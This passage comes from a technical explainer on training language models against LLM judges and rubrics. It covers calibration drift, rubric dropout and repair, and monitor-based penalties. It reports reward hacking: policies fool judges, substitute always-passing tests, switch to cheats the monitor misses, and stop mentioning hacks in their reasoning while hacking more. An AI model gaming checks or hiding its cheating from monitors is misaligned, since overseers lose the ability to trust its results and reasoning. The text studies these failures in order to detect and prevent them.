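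Some training methods update the rubric automatically at every step. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, started with human-written criteria for each prompt. At each step, they paired eight answers from the current policy with eight from a comparison model, either the original model or the policy from the previous step. The language model o3-mini compared the answers in each pair, listed differences the rubric didn't cover, and turned them into weighted criteria. About eight new criteria per prompt remained after duplicates were removed.

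Suppose a rubric only requires an answer to mention the risks of leftover antibiotics. One answer does so in two plain sentences, and another in a page of pharmacology. Both pass, but comparing them could lead to a new criterion that requires answers to explain the risks in language a patient can follow.

Rezaei and colleagues also prove a limit on the harm from missing criteria. If true quality is a weighted sum of criteria and the rubric contains only some of them, then

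error in the training update ≤ typical size of the policy's gradient × total weight of the missing criteria

The gradient here measures how much an answer's probability changes when the policy's parameters change. Adding a missing criterion lowers the limit. But the proof assumes that every criterion in the rubric belongs there, so it doesn't cover the harm from adding a bad one.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with fixed or updated rubrics, using separate runs for general and expert prompts. The table shows the version that compared each policy with its previous step:

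| Test | Before training | Fixed human rubrics | Updated rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| General prompts, rubric score | 55.4 | 61.0 | 63.2 |
| Expert prompts, rubric score | 33.6 | 39.2 | 41.5 |
| AlpacaEval, win rate | 30.0 | 46.4 | 55.0 |
| AlpacaEval, win rate adjusted for length | 28.2 | 28.0 | 30.4 |
| Arena-Hard, win rate | 50.0 | 52.4 | 56.5 |
| GPQA-Diamond, accuracy | 34.7 | 36.2 | 38.1 |

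The gains of just over two points in the first two rows are evidence that the policy improved on the original standard, not just on criteria that o3-mini had invented, because those tests used only human-written criteria and new prompts. The largest gain, 8.6 points on AlpacaEval, shrinks to 2.4 after adjusting for length, so much of it may reflect the judge's preference for longer answers. GPQA-Diamond has only 198 questions, so the gain there amounts to about four more correct answers.

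*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) used a related method to train a model that searches for sources and writes long reports with citations. A language model first searched for documents on each question and wrote a set of criteria that stayed in place throughout training. At every training step, the language model also read the policy's answers and search results and proposed new criteria. Some rewarded useful information the policy had found, and others penalised behaviour such as copying retrieved text word for word to improve the citation score. The system dropped any new criterion on which all the answers scored the same, and kept those on which the scores varied most.

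Training raised the average score on four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6. Most of this gain didn't depend on updating the rubric. When Shao and colleagues trained with only the initial criteria, the average over three of the benchmarks was at most two points lower, although the gap widened as training went on.

Other results show even smaller gains. In *EvoRubric* (2026), a separate project from *EvoRubrics*, training with an externally updated rubric gave an average score of 53.19 on five tests, compared with 52.90 for a fixed rubric. In a second set of results, the averages were 59.07 and 59.05. On the evidence so far, updating a rubric may add a few points, but a good fixed rubric provides most of the benefit.

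One reason may be that new criteria come from the policy's own answers. Rezaei and colleagues told o3-mini to base every criterion on one of the two answers rather than its own knowledge. This keeps the criteria relevant, but if neither answer warns about allergic reactions, for example, comparing them can't reveal that the warning is missing. Shao and colleagues' initial search partly avoids this problem because it brings in facts that the policy may not have mentioned.

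### Why updated scores are hard to compare

Updating a rubric lets it cover things it missed, but also changes what the score means. The earlier antibiotics rubric has three criteria, with weights of 5, 3 and 2. In January, a typical answer meets the first and third and scores 0.70. In February, the developer adds "explains the risks clearly" with a weight of 4. By March, a typical answer meets all three original criteria but not the new one, so it scores 10/14, or 0.71. Under the original rubric, the typical score would have risen from 0.70 to 1.00, but the recorded score barely changed.

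The problem is worse if the system keeps only the criteria on which answers differ most. Scores on a pass-or-fail criterion vary most when half the answers pass. As the policy learns to meet one criterion, the system replaces it with another that half the answers fail, so the average score could stay near 0.5 however much the policy improves. This may partly explain why Shao and colleagues found that a higher training reward didn't always mean better benchmark results.

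A developer can avoid much of this confusion by training with an updated rubric and measuring with a fixed one, as Rezaei and colleagues did. The fixed rubric shows whether the policy is improving by the original standard. But it can't show progress on criteria added later, and it will eventually become outdated too.

### Re-scoring old answers

When the judge or the measurement rubric has to change, an anchor set can show how much of a change in scores comes from the new way of grading. This is a fixed collection of old answers, saved with their original scores. The developer scores them again with the new judge and splits the recorded change into two parts:

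recorded change = (new judge on old answers − old judge on old answers) + (new judge on new answers − new judge on old answers)

The first bracket compares the old and new judges' scores on the same answers, so it measures the effect of changing the judge. The second measures the change in the policy, using the new judge's scores for both sets of answers. Both sets must respond to the same prompts, or a change in prompt difficulty could look like a change in the policy.

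Suppose these are the shares of answers that pass "explains the risks clearly":

| | Old answers | New answers |
|---|---|---|
| Old judge | 60% | 80% |
| New judge | 45% | 55% |

The policy improved by 10 percentage points, but the developer's records show a fall from 60% to 55% because the new judge is 15 points stricter. The developer can separate the two effects by re-scoring the old answers with the new judge. This requires only those answers and their saved scores, so it works even if the provider has withdrawn the old judge.

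Using the same answers for both judges also makes the comparison more precise. Suppose the anchor set has 200 answers, and the new judge fails 40 that the old judge passed and passes 10 that the old judge failed. The pass rate falls by 15 points, with a 95% interval of about ±7 points. If each judge had instead scored a different random set of 200 answers, the interval would be about ±10 points.

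If the old judge is still available, it should score the new answers too. In this example it shows an improvement of 20 points, twice as much as the new judge does. If the policy was trained against the old judge, it may have learned to exploit that judge's errors. But the new judge might also be failing kinds of good answer it doesn't recognise, as Singh and colleagues' older judges did. Only trusted labels on some of the new answers can show which explanation is right, and the new judge's error rates have to be measured again either way.

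Shan and Shao propose a single number for drift, also based on re-scoring a fixed set of answers:

drift = 1 − correlation between the current scores and the original scores

They state that nobody has tested this measure, and it would miss some important changes. If a new judge scores every answer one point lower, the correlation is still 1 and the measured drift is zero, even though the average has fallen by a point. If the judge stays the same, the old answers will get the same scores apart from noise, so the measure would stay near zero even if the policy had learned to satisfy the wording of every criterion without improving.

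Any anchor set of only old answers has this second weakness, because those answers show none of the habits the policy has picked up since. A developer can reduce the problem by keeping the old answers and adding some from each new version of the policy.

The same method can detect changes in people's standards. Physicians can regrade some of the answers they graded earlier, without seeing their first marks. If they now fail explanations of risk that they used to pass, the old and new labels don't measure the same thing, and the physicians need to regrade the old answers before anyone combines the two sets of labels.

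## Why does a judge's calibration fail after training?

A judge's calibration can fail after training even if the prompts, rubric and judge stay the same. The developer learned how scores relate to true quality from one policy's answers, and training changes those answers. Landesberg and Narayan (2025) call this transport failure in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, to distinguish it from the more familiar case in which the prompts change. For example, if the judge favours confidence and the policy learns to answer the same medical questions more confidently, a score of 8 no longer indicates the same quality as before.

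### How a correction can double the true figure

Take the judge from the earlier examples, with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.7, and a model that is right half the time. The judge passes 60% of its answers, and the Rogan–Gladen correction recovers the true accuracy of 0.5. The developer then trains the model against this judge. Wrong answers that the judge accepts earn the reward, so they become more common. Specificity falls to 0.3 and true accuracy to 0.4, which gives

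raw pass rate = 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.78

old correction = (0.78 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.80

The developer's records now show accuracy rising from 50% to 80%, but it actually fell to 40%. The 95% interval around the 80% estimate is only about ±8 percentage points with 200 labels in the original calibration set, because it accounts for chance variation in those labels but not for a change in the judge's error rates.

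A judge's calibration can fail after training because the policy makes different mistakes, even though the judge hasn't changed. The judge's specificity, the share of wrong answers it rejects, is an average over the mistakes a particular policy makes. Suppose the judge rejects 90% of ordinary mistakes but only 10% of mistakes in neat, confident solutions. If a quarter of the wrong answers are neat and confident, its specificity is 0.7. If training raises that share to three quarters, its specificity falls to 0.3.

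In this example the correction does slightly more harm than good, since the raw score is 0.38 too high and the corrected one is 0.40 too high. If only specificity changes, then

error in the old correction = (1 − accuracy) × fall in specificity / (old sensitivity + old specificity − 1)

Measuring the judge's error rates again would fix the bias, because (0.78 + 0.30 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.30 − 1) = 0.40. But training has removed most of the judge's value for measuring this model. The denominator has shrunk from 0.6 to 0.2, so 200 new labels, split evenly between right and wrong answers, would give an interval of ± 0.29. If people marked 200 random answers without using the judge, the interval would be ± 0.07.

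### Which changes the correction survives

Lee and colleagues prove that the Rogan–Gladen correction remains unbiased under distribution shift, by which they mean a change in the mix of good and bad answers while the judge's error rates stay the same. This doesn't contradict the worked example, because training there changes the error rates too.

Landesberg and Narayan checked this claim on 9,999 pairs of chatbot answers. They varied the share of calibration pairs in which people preferred the first answer, but kept the test set fixed. The Rogan–Gladen estimate was off by less than 0.007 on average, while their own method was off by 0.14 when that share was 30% or 70% instead of about 51%.

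Lee and colleagues acknowledge that differences in length, style or type of prompt could change the judge's error rates. They suggest measuring the error rates separately for groups such as short and long answers, then combining the corrected results. That would work in the example if the developer knew to separate neat answers from untidy ones, but training may exploit a feature that nobody thought to measure separately.

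Error rates can differ even between models that have never trained against the judge. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test. When Mistral Large judged the biology answers, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. Sharing error rates between the two models produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse. Sharing them caused much less trouble for the mathematics answers, so a developer can't assume that a shared calibration that works in one subject will work in another.

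### How far specificity falls in real training

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on imperfect verifiers, cites a case in which a verifier's specificity fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the models it graded became stronger. According to the review, tests on fixed sets of answers may understate the errors that appear in training.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, measured those errors directly. He trained two small Qwen2.5 models on school mathematics problems, using GRPO with various LLM judges that could see the problem and the solution but not the correct answer. Before training, he set each judge's pass mark so that it accepted 80% of correct answers, and then kept it fixed. The table shows some results for the smaller, 0.5-billion-parameter policy. The accuracy figures come from 200 separate problems.

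| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted in steps 101–150 | Accuracy before training | Accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45% | 99% | 33% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 27% | 86% | 33% | 25% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 27% | 89% | 33% | 21% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28% | 76% | 33% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16% | 47% | 33% | 33% |

The specificity of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge therefore fell from 0.73 to 0.14, a larger drop than in the worked example. After only about 26 training steps, this judge was already accepting more than 63% of wrong answers. The largest Qwen judge held up best, but its specificity still fell from 0.84 to 0.53. One answer it accepted, from the larger policy, was correct until the last line, which gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31.

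Before training, the 3-billion-parameter judge accepted 80% of right answers. It now accepts 86% of wrong ones. If it still accepts at least 80% of right answers, it passes more than 80% of all answers, and the old correction would put accuracy above 100%. That impossible figure would prove that the calibration has failed, but a failed calibration can also give a believable figure, such as the 0.80 in the worked example.

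The judge's reward isn't the only reason these small policies failed to become more accurate. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy's accuracy rose by about five percentage points, but the smaller policy made no detectable gain.

Not every imperfect reward deteriorates like this. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) describes 800-step training runs with automatic verifiers that sometimes reward wrong answers. By criteria set in advance, the share of these false positives did not detectably grow. In one of the two groups of runs, though, the experiment had about a 63% chance of missing a rise of four percentage points. Gaps in a verifier may also be harder for a policy to exploit than a language model's preference for neat solutions.

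### Testing the calibration on each new policy

Landesberg and Narayan propose testing the calibration on every new policy before trusting it. Their method, called Causal Judge Evaluation, begins with a small set of answers that have both a judge's score and a trusted label. It fits a curve from scores to labels using isotonic regression, which requires only that a higher score never leads to a lower prediction. Suppose equal numbers of answers score 5, 6, 7 and 8, and their average labels are 0.3, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.8. The labels for 6 and 7 are in the wrong order, so the method replaces both with their average, 0.45, and leaves the others unchanged, which keeps the overall average the same. A second version also accounts for answer length, which helps when a judge favours long answers.

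For each new policy, the developer collects a few more trusted labels, typically 50 to 200, and calculates

mean residual = average of (trusted label − calibrated score)

If the calibration still holds on average, the mean residual differs from zero only by chance. If it clearly differs from zero, the developer should either recalibrate on the new policy's answers or not report an absolute score for that policy.

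In the worked example, the calibrated scores are 0.75 for a pass and 0.125 for a fail, the proportions of passed and failed answers that are correct before training. After training, the judge passes 78% of answers, so the predicted accuracy is 0.78 × 0.75 + 0.22 × 0.125, or 0.61. The true accuracy is 0.40, so the mean residual is −0.21. With 100 labels, the 95% interval is about ± 0.10, narrow enough to show that the calibration has failed.

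Landesberg and Narayan tried the method on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4.1-nano was the judge, and GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much, supplied the trusted labels on a scale from 0 to 1. Five policies answered every prompt:

- Llama 3.3 70B with an ordinary system prompt, whose answers they used to fit the calibration
- the same model and prompt with a different random seed
- the same model with a different system prompt
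- the larger Llama 3.1 405B
- a policy that gave deliberately poor, confusing answers.

Without calibration, the usual 95% intervals around the judge's average scores contained the true value in none of 50 repetitions. Calibrating the scores but treating the fitted curve as exact raised this to between 15% and 52%, depending on the sample. It reached about 95% when they also corrected for the average residual and refitted the curve on many random resamples of the data, so that the intervals reflected uncertainty in the calibration itself. (These figures leave out the deliberately unhelpful policy.)

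Calibration made less difference to the rankings. Raw scores ranked two policies correctly 90.9% of the time, and calibrated scores that allowed for length did so 94.4% of the time. With all the prompts and trusted labels for 5% of them, the figure was 99%. This cost about a fourteenth as much as having GPT-5 label everything, not counting the labels for the residual tests. Four of the ten pairs included the unhelpful policy, which was probably easy to place last.

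The residual test passed the other three new policies and flagged the unhelpful one, whose mean residual of −0.31 meant that the calibrated judge overrated that policy's answers by almost a third of the scale on average. This didn't change the policy's rank, so Landesberg and Narayan would still report the ranking but withhold the policy's score. In a separate test on programming problems, GPT-4o-mini overrated its own programs by 0.065, which suggests a developer should be particularly careful when a model judges itself.

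### What the residual test can miss

Nobody trained any of these policies against the judge. The unhelpful policy was deliberately bad, so it is a poor stand-in for a policy trained for hundreds of steps to raise its score from the judge. The experiment shows that the test can detect a large failure, but not how early it would detect one that develops during training.

The trusted labels also came from a model, GPT-5. If a trained policy's answers fool GPT-5 as much as they fool the judge, the mean residual will be zero and the calibration will pass. This is a realistic risk, because Liu and colleagues trained policies that fooled two strong judges.

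A mean residual of zero can also hide errors that cancel out. Suppose a judge overrates half of a policy's answers by 0.2 and underrates the other half by 0.2. The policy's average score is right, but further training will favour the overrated half, and the next version of the policy may fail the test. Passing is therefore evidence only about the saved copy of the policy that was tested. Landesberg and Narayan suggest checking the residual separately in each tenth of the score range, which would catch some of these cases but needs more labels.

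Training can also push scores beyond the range in the calibration set. If the highest labelled answers scored 8 and had an average label of 0.8, isotonic regression also maps scores of 9 and 10 to 0.8, even though the calibration set has no answers with those scores. The developer can detect this without new labels by counting the scores that fall outside the calibration range.

Similar accuracy on the old and new answers is a less reliable sign that a judge's calibration still holds. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested this by moving calibrations between eight subject areas, using 13 judges and 1,176 combinations. The change in a judge's accuracy correlated at only 0.25 with how badly the calibration failed, and the interval around that figure included zero. With answers from a second model, the correlation was 0.09.

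In the worked example, the judge starts with an overall accuracy of 80%. Its accuracy falls to 72% if the model gets only a tenth of its answers right and the judge's error rates stay the same. In that case, the Rogan–Gladen correction still recovers the model's true accuracy exactly. The judge's accuracy also falls to 72% if the model is still right half the time but the judge's specificity drops to 0.54. The old correction then estimates the model's accuracy as 0.63 instead of 0.50.

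### The surrogate paradox

In a well-known medical case, a measure stopped tracking what it stood for. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are associated with a higher risk of death, so doctors used drugs that suppressed them. A later trial tested two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, only in patients whose irregular heartbeats the drugs could suppress. Over an average of about ten months, 63 of the 755 patients who took a drug died, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo.

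An irregular heartbeat was the surrogate here, a convenient measure used in place of the outcome that matters. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* defines the surrogate paradox as a case in which a treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate is associated with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. This can happen if the treatment also affects the outcome in a way the surrogate doesn't measure.

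A judge's score is also a surrogate, and training is the treatment. The worked example meets all three conditions. Training raises the pass rate from 60% to 78%. After training, passed answers are still more likely to be correct than failed ones (46% compared with 18%). But the overall share of correct answers falls from 50% to 40%. A developer who checked only that the judge still passed right answers more often than wrong ones might conclude that training had worked.

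The risk is arguably greater with a judge than with a drug. Reinforcement learning favours anything that raises the judge's score, including changes that make the answers worse, whereas nobody chose the heart drugs for their harmful effects.

### Adjusting the calibration as the policy changes

A developer can try to adjust a judge's calibration at every training step instead of waiting for it to fail. *Range-GRPO* (Lee, Noh and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach, replacing each single reward with an interval that is wide when the reward is uncertain.

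A frozen LLM judge reduces each answer to five features, which the paper calls its judgment state. A small model, fitted on labelled answers, uses those features to predict an expected reward between 0 and 1. The method then compares these predictions with the true rewards on a second labelled set. If 90% of them are within 0.1 of the true reward, a new answer with an expected reward of 0.7 gets the interval 0.6 to 0.8. This is a simple form of conformal calibration, which guarantees that about 90% of such intervals contain the true reward if the new answers come from the same source as the labelled ones.

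*SCOPE* (2026) uses conformal calibration to keep a judge's error rate below a chosen limit when it compares pairs of answers. This guarantee can fail when the test data comes from a different source than the calibration data. With a limit of 10%, calibrating on an easy benchmark and testing on a harder one produced error rates of up to 20%.

Range-GRPO therefore reweights the labelled answers as the policy changes. At every step, the current policy generates new answers, and a classifier learns to distinguish their features from those of the original answers. Labelled answers that resemble the new ones then get more weight. Suppose 95 of 100 labelled answers are plainly written, with prediction errors of 0.1, and the other five sound very confident, with errors of 0.3. At first, intervals of ± 0.1 cover at least 90% of the errors. If training makes half of the policy's answers sound confident,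 the five confident examples together get half of the total weight, and the intervals must widen to ± 0.3 to cover 90%.

The policy update then gives less weight to uncertain comparisons. For answers i and j with interval midpoints c and half-widths h,

push from comparing i with j = (cᵢ − cⱼ) × λ / (hᵢ + hⱼ + λ)

The algorithm adds up these pushes for each answer and divides the sum by the number of answers in the group. The constant λ controls how much the widths matter. It was 1 in the main experiment, so even the widest possible intervals can only halve a push.

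Lee, Noh and colleagues used Range-GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 1,024 mathematics prompts with known answers and 1,024 prompts from other subjects whose answers they withheld. The model averaged 42.7% on mathematics tests and 56.6% on tests in other subjects. The best competing method given the same answers scored 40.6% and 52.9%. Ordinary training with answers to all the prompts scored 41.9% and 57.8%, so Range-GRPO did about as well with half the answers. But the researchers ran each of their own set-ups only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

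In a smaller experiment, a policy had to choose the best of ten words, and about 93% of the intervals contained the true reward during training, above the target of 90%. The features in that task were fixed properties of the words, such as how common they are, so there was no LLM judge to exploit. All the methods compared used the same adjusted intervals, so Range-GRPO's higher accuracy there came from how it compared the answers, not from adjusting the calibration.

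The adjustment assumes that answers with the same features have about the same true reward after training as before, even if the mix of features changes. Training against a judge can break this assumption. The prediction model and the labelled answers stay fixed, so if the policy learns to write confident answers that are much worse than the five confident examples, the calibration set won't reflect this. In the worked example, the share of passed answers that are correct falls from 75% to 46%, so the assumption fails if the only feature is whether the judge passes an answer. More detailed features could help, but only if they distinguish the new wrong answers from the right ones.

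## How can a judge be used in training without having the last word?

A developer who trains on a judge's score can still decide which criteria count, what the policy learns from a suspicious answer, and when training stops. Panels and answer-first judging are meant to make the judge more accurate, and a KL penalty limits how far the policy moves. The judge will still make mistakes, so the remedies below are meant to limit what the policy gains from those mistakes.

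### Changing the criteria at every step

A fixed rubric rewards the same trick every time. If many medical rubrics include "is well organised", a policy that opens every answer with a tidy list can collect that credit throughout training. *Rubric Dropout* makes such tricks less dependable by leaving out a random part of the rubric:

1. For each prompt, the system drops a chosen fraction of the criteria, always keeping at least three.
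2. It scores all the answers to that prompt on the criteria that remain.
3. At the next training step, it draws a new selection.

All the answers to a prompt need the same criteria because GRPO compares them with one another. The method takes no extra compute to grade, since the judge marks the whole rubric in one call anyway.

Dropping criteria makes the reward vary more, especially for an answer whose lead comes from a single criterion. Suppose one answer leads its group on one criterion worth 4 points, and another leads on four criteria worth 1 point each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both answers keep an average lead of 2 points. But the first answer's lead is either 4 or 0, a standard deviation of 2, while the second's has a standard deviation of 1. The researchers offer this as an intuition for why the method might work, not as an established mechanism.

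They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, using GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted as a reference judge and scored the policy on prompts and rubrics from outside the training data. The medical test was HealthBench-Hard, a difficult part of HealthBench, and the science test was ResearchQA, a set of research questions. The table shows the reference scores for the largest model:

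| Criteria dropped | Medicine, peak | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout hardly changed the peak, but it reduced the decline afterwards. Across three model sizes, two subjects and two dropout rates, it raised the late average in 11 of 12 comparisons and made no difference in the other. In science, the largest model's score still fell by 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria dropped, compared with 21.5 points with the full rubric.

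The medical evidence is weaker than it looks in the table, because the researchers ran nearly every set-up only once. They did train the 4-billion-parameter medical model twice with half the criteria dropped, and its late averages were 26.2 and 23.1. The average without dropout was 23.2, so only the first run showed a gain. The 7-point gain in science is harder to explain by chance.

The researchers recommend dropping 30–50% of the criteria. In their medical experiment with the largest model, the late average changed by +0.6 points with 20% dropped, +1.0 with 30%, +0.4 with 40%, +2.0 with 50% and −0.5 with 60%. These differences are smaller than the gap between the two repeated runs, so the best rate remains uncertain. An upper limit is plausible because too few criteria may remain to cover everything that matters.

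Repeated criteria weaken dropout. One medical rubric about a common elbow injury in young children gave the usual age range in several slightly different criteria. If three criteria state the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three disappear only 12.5% of the time. A variant called block dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group as a unit. In the main comparisons, it beat ordinary dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points for every model size and subject. But the researchers trained one medical model twice and used the later runs in the comparison. In the earlier runs, block dropout did worse than ordinary dropout by 1.1 points.

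### Repairing the rubric before training

Dropout can't help with something the rubric never mentions. The antibiotics rubric, for example, doesn't penalise the false claim that two days of pills will cure any bacterial infection. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, describe a way to find such gaps before training begins. Their system, RubricArmor, repeats these steps:

1. An attacker reads the rubric and writes an answer that should pass every criterion but fail the user.
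2. A grader checks whether the answer gets full marks.
3. A quality judge, which can't see the rubric, decides whether the flaw is real and serious.
4. If it is, a repairer edits the rubric.
5. The edit stands only if the flawed answer now loses marks and a reviewer finds that the valid criteria are still intact.

The process ends after seven rounds, or earlier if three rounds in a row produce no accepted edit. For the antibiotics question, the process might add a criterion against false claims about how quickly the pills work.

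Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested the rubrics on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. With the repaired rubrics, the better answer scored higher 77.1% of the time, averaged over nine sets of pairs, compared with 70.1% for the unrepaired rubrics and 74.0% for the best competing method. When the attacker only described possible flaws instead of writing out flawed answers, accuracy rose to just 71.7%. The rubrics barely grew, from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria on one benchmark, so the gain didn't come from adding a long list of prohibitions.

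The researchers then used the rubrics to train three small Qwen models on 2,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. On five scores from three general benchmarks, RubricArmor came first in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and score. For Qwen2.5-7B, the length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate rose from 28.9% to 33.6%, compared with 30.2% for unrepaired rubrics. The model's score on HealthBench-Hard, where physicians wrote the criteria, rose from 28.9 to 32.2.

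However, GPT-4.1 graded all of these tests and the closely related GPT-4.1-mini supplied the rewards, so the two may share biases. Training was also short, at fewer than 50 updates (three passes through 2,000 prompts, 128 at a time), whereas the medical score in *Rubric Dropout* peaked at around step 240. The batch sizes may differ, but RubricArmor's results are better evidence that repaired rubrics speed up early learning than that they prevent a later decline.

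RubricArmor needs many model calls for each rubric, but only once, before training. A more serious limitation is that the same language model acts as attacker, quality judge, repairer and reviewer. If that model wrongly accepts the claim that two days of pills are enough, it won't flag the claim as a flaw, and the rubric will stay unchanged.

### When a penalty teaches concealment

Sometimes a developer already has a monitor that detects part of the problem, such as a program that recognises one kind of cheating. If the developer takes marks off every answer the monitor flags, the monitor becomes part of the reward, and the policy can learn to exploit what it misses.

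*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tiny model that answered questions such as what colour a banana is. A flawed reward added a bonus for the words "actually", "exactly", "quite" and "indeed", and a monitor detected all of them except "indeed". After training with a penalty for flagged answers, the model consistently used "indeed".

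Qwen3-8B did something similar on a harder task. It had to combine a list of numbers to reach a target, then return a solution program and a program to test it. It earned the reward if the solution passed the returned test. The model could cheat by substituting a test that always passed, or by deleting the rule that it must use each number once. The monitor detected only substituted tests. Without intervention, the model substituted the test in most of its answers. With a penalty, it stopped substituting tests but deleted the rule in about 26% of answers. A developer who relied on the monitor would have concluded that the model no longer cheated.

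The same thing can happen to a model's written reasoning, which developers often read for signs of cheating. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the reasoning as well. According to a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent during training, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model used without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

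If the number of hacks also grew by 26%, 1,000 hacks at the start would have become 1,260 by the end. Silent hacks would have risen from 112 to about 459, while openly discussed ones would have fallen only from 888 to about 801. A developer who counted suspicious words would have seen a large improvement while hacking increased. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests the penalty caused the change. The penalised run was small and wasn't part of any released model, but Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, use it to explain why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

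### Storing the hacks where they can be deleted

Ward and colleagues propose GRAFT, in which the monitor determines which part of the network learns from each answer but does not change the reward. GRAFT freezes the original model and adds two sets of new parameters, one to keep and one to discard. If the monitor flags an answer, only the discard set learns from it. Otherwise both sets learn. When training ends, the developer deletes the discard set.

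The model is also trained with only the keep set switched on, so that it still works after the deletion. In the number puzzle experiment, this training used separate programming problems that gave it no chance to cheat.

By the end of that experiment, the full model replaced the test in up to 38% of answers. After the researchers deleted the discard set, cheating of every kind fell almost to zero. On a version where cheating was impossible, the model's solve rate was also about 16 percentage points higher than before training. When both sets learned from every answer, deleting one still left cheating in about 22% of answers, so the monitor's flags were needed to remove the cheating.

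It is less obvious why GRAFT also prevented the cheating that the monitor couldn't detect. In this experiment, the full model could earn the full reward by substituting the test, so it had little to gain from also deleting the rule. Under a penalty, substituting the test was no longer worthwhile, so the model had more to gain from deleting the rule. This can't be the whole explanation, because in some simpler experiments the full model used undetected tricks, and GRAFT still reduced them.

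Deleting the discard set can remove useful skills, because that set also learns from honest answers, and GRAFT often taught the intended task less well than a penalty did. If the full model cheats all the time, it produces no honest answers to learn from. Without practice with the keep set, performance fell nearly to zero in two of six simple environments, although this practice made no significant difference in the number puzzle.

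The reinforcement learning experiments used models of at most 8 billion parameters and monitors that followed simple rules. Ward and colleagues also chose tasks where they knew penalties would fail, so the results don't show how common such failures are. A test with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 trained the model to imitate recorded work on coding tasks, without reinforcement learning. When a prompt told the models to cheat, the GRAFT model cheated on none of 99 tasks, while a model trained on perfectly filtered data cheated on about 30%. Without that prompt, models trained with most methods cheated on fewer than 5% of tasks, so the comparison was inconclusive.

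Nobody has shown that GRAFT works with an LLM grader as the monitor. A developer would probably need one for medical advice, because a simple program can recognise a test that always passes but not a misleading sentence about antibiotics. *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* tried a related method that needs no labelled examples of cheating. That method suppressed about 63% of the cheating, while methods with labels suppressed nearly all of it.

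### Keeping one reading out of training

A developer needs a measurement that training hasn't influenced to tell whether any of these methods has worked. Dietz explains why in *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component*, using search and retrieval systems as an example. Developers of these systems use LLM judges to rank documents and filter training data, and researchers then use similar judges to compare the finished systems.

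Dietz illustrates the circularity with BM25, a classic keyword-matching method. If researchers defined the relevant documents as the top 20 that BM25 returned, BM25 would get a perfect score however poor its results were. Filtering training data with a judge has a similar but milder effect. If a judge overrates medical answers that claim to follow guidelines, a model trained only on the answers the judge scores highest learns to make that claim. The same judge will then rate that model above a rival trained on unfiltered answers, even if its advice is no better.

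Dietz accepts the use of judges to build systems, and points out that the improvements hold up when people assess the results, but objects to treating a judge as permanently validated. A judge's agreement with people about last year's systems may not carry over to this year's, which may have learned to score well with that judge. Changing the evaluation, for example by using a panel of judges or rewording the prompt, doesn't solve the problem for long, because developers can train on the new version too. Dietz therefore wants people to assess the current systems afresh in every round of evaluation.

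A developer can also use a separate judge's scores to decide when to stop training. In the science runs of *Rubric Dropout*, the largest model's reference score peaked near step 200. Without dropout, stopping there would have left the score about 17 points above its average over steps 400 to 600, while dropout preserved at most 7 points. Dropout is therefore most useful to a developer who can't afford a good reference judge or doesn't trust the one available.

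The cost depends on how precise the check has to be. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost at least 20 times as much per token as the training judge. Suppose the training judge grades 1,000 answers at every step. Checking 1,000 answers every 20 steps with a judge that costs 20 times as much would double the grading bill, while checking 200 would add only a fifth. But if the score on a single prompt typically changes by 30 points between two checkpoints, the standard error of the average change is 0.95 points with 1,000 prompts and 2.1 with 200. The larger check would reliably detect a fall of 3 points, but the smaller one might miss it. (The self-internalisation gap needs no reference judge, but it can't detect what the rubric leaves out.)

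### How a held-out judge comes under pressure

Every decision that depends on a held-out judge also selects for that judge's errors. A 600-step run checked every 20 steps has 30 checkpoints. If all 30 were equally good and each reading had independent noise of one point, the highest reading would be about two points too high on average. The developer would pick that checkpoint and report an improvement that didn't exist.

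Scoring the chosen checkpoint again on new prompts removes this exaggeration, because the lucky noise doesn't recur, but it doesn't remove the judge's bias. If the held-out judge scores long answers too highly, a developer who uses it to choose the checkpoint, the dropout rate and the next starting model will tend to pick the option that produces longer answers each time.

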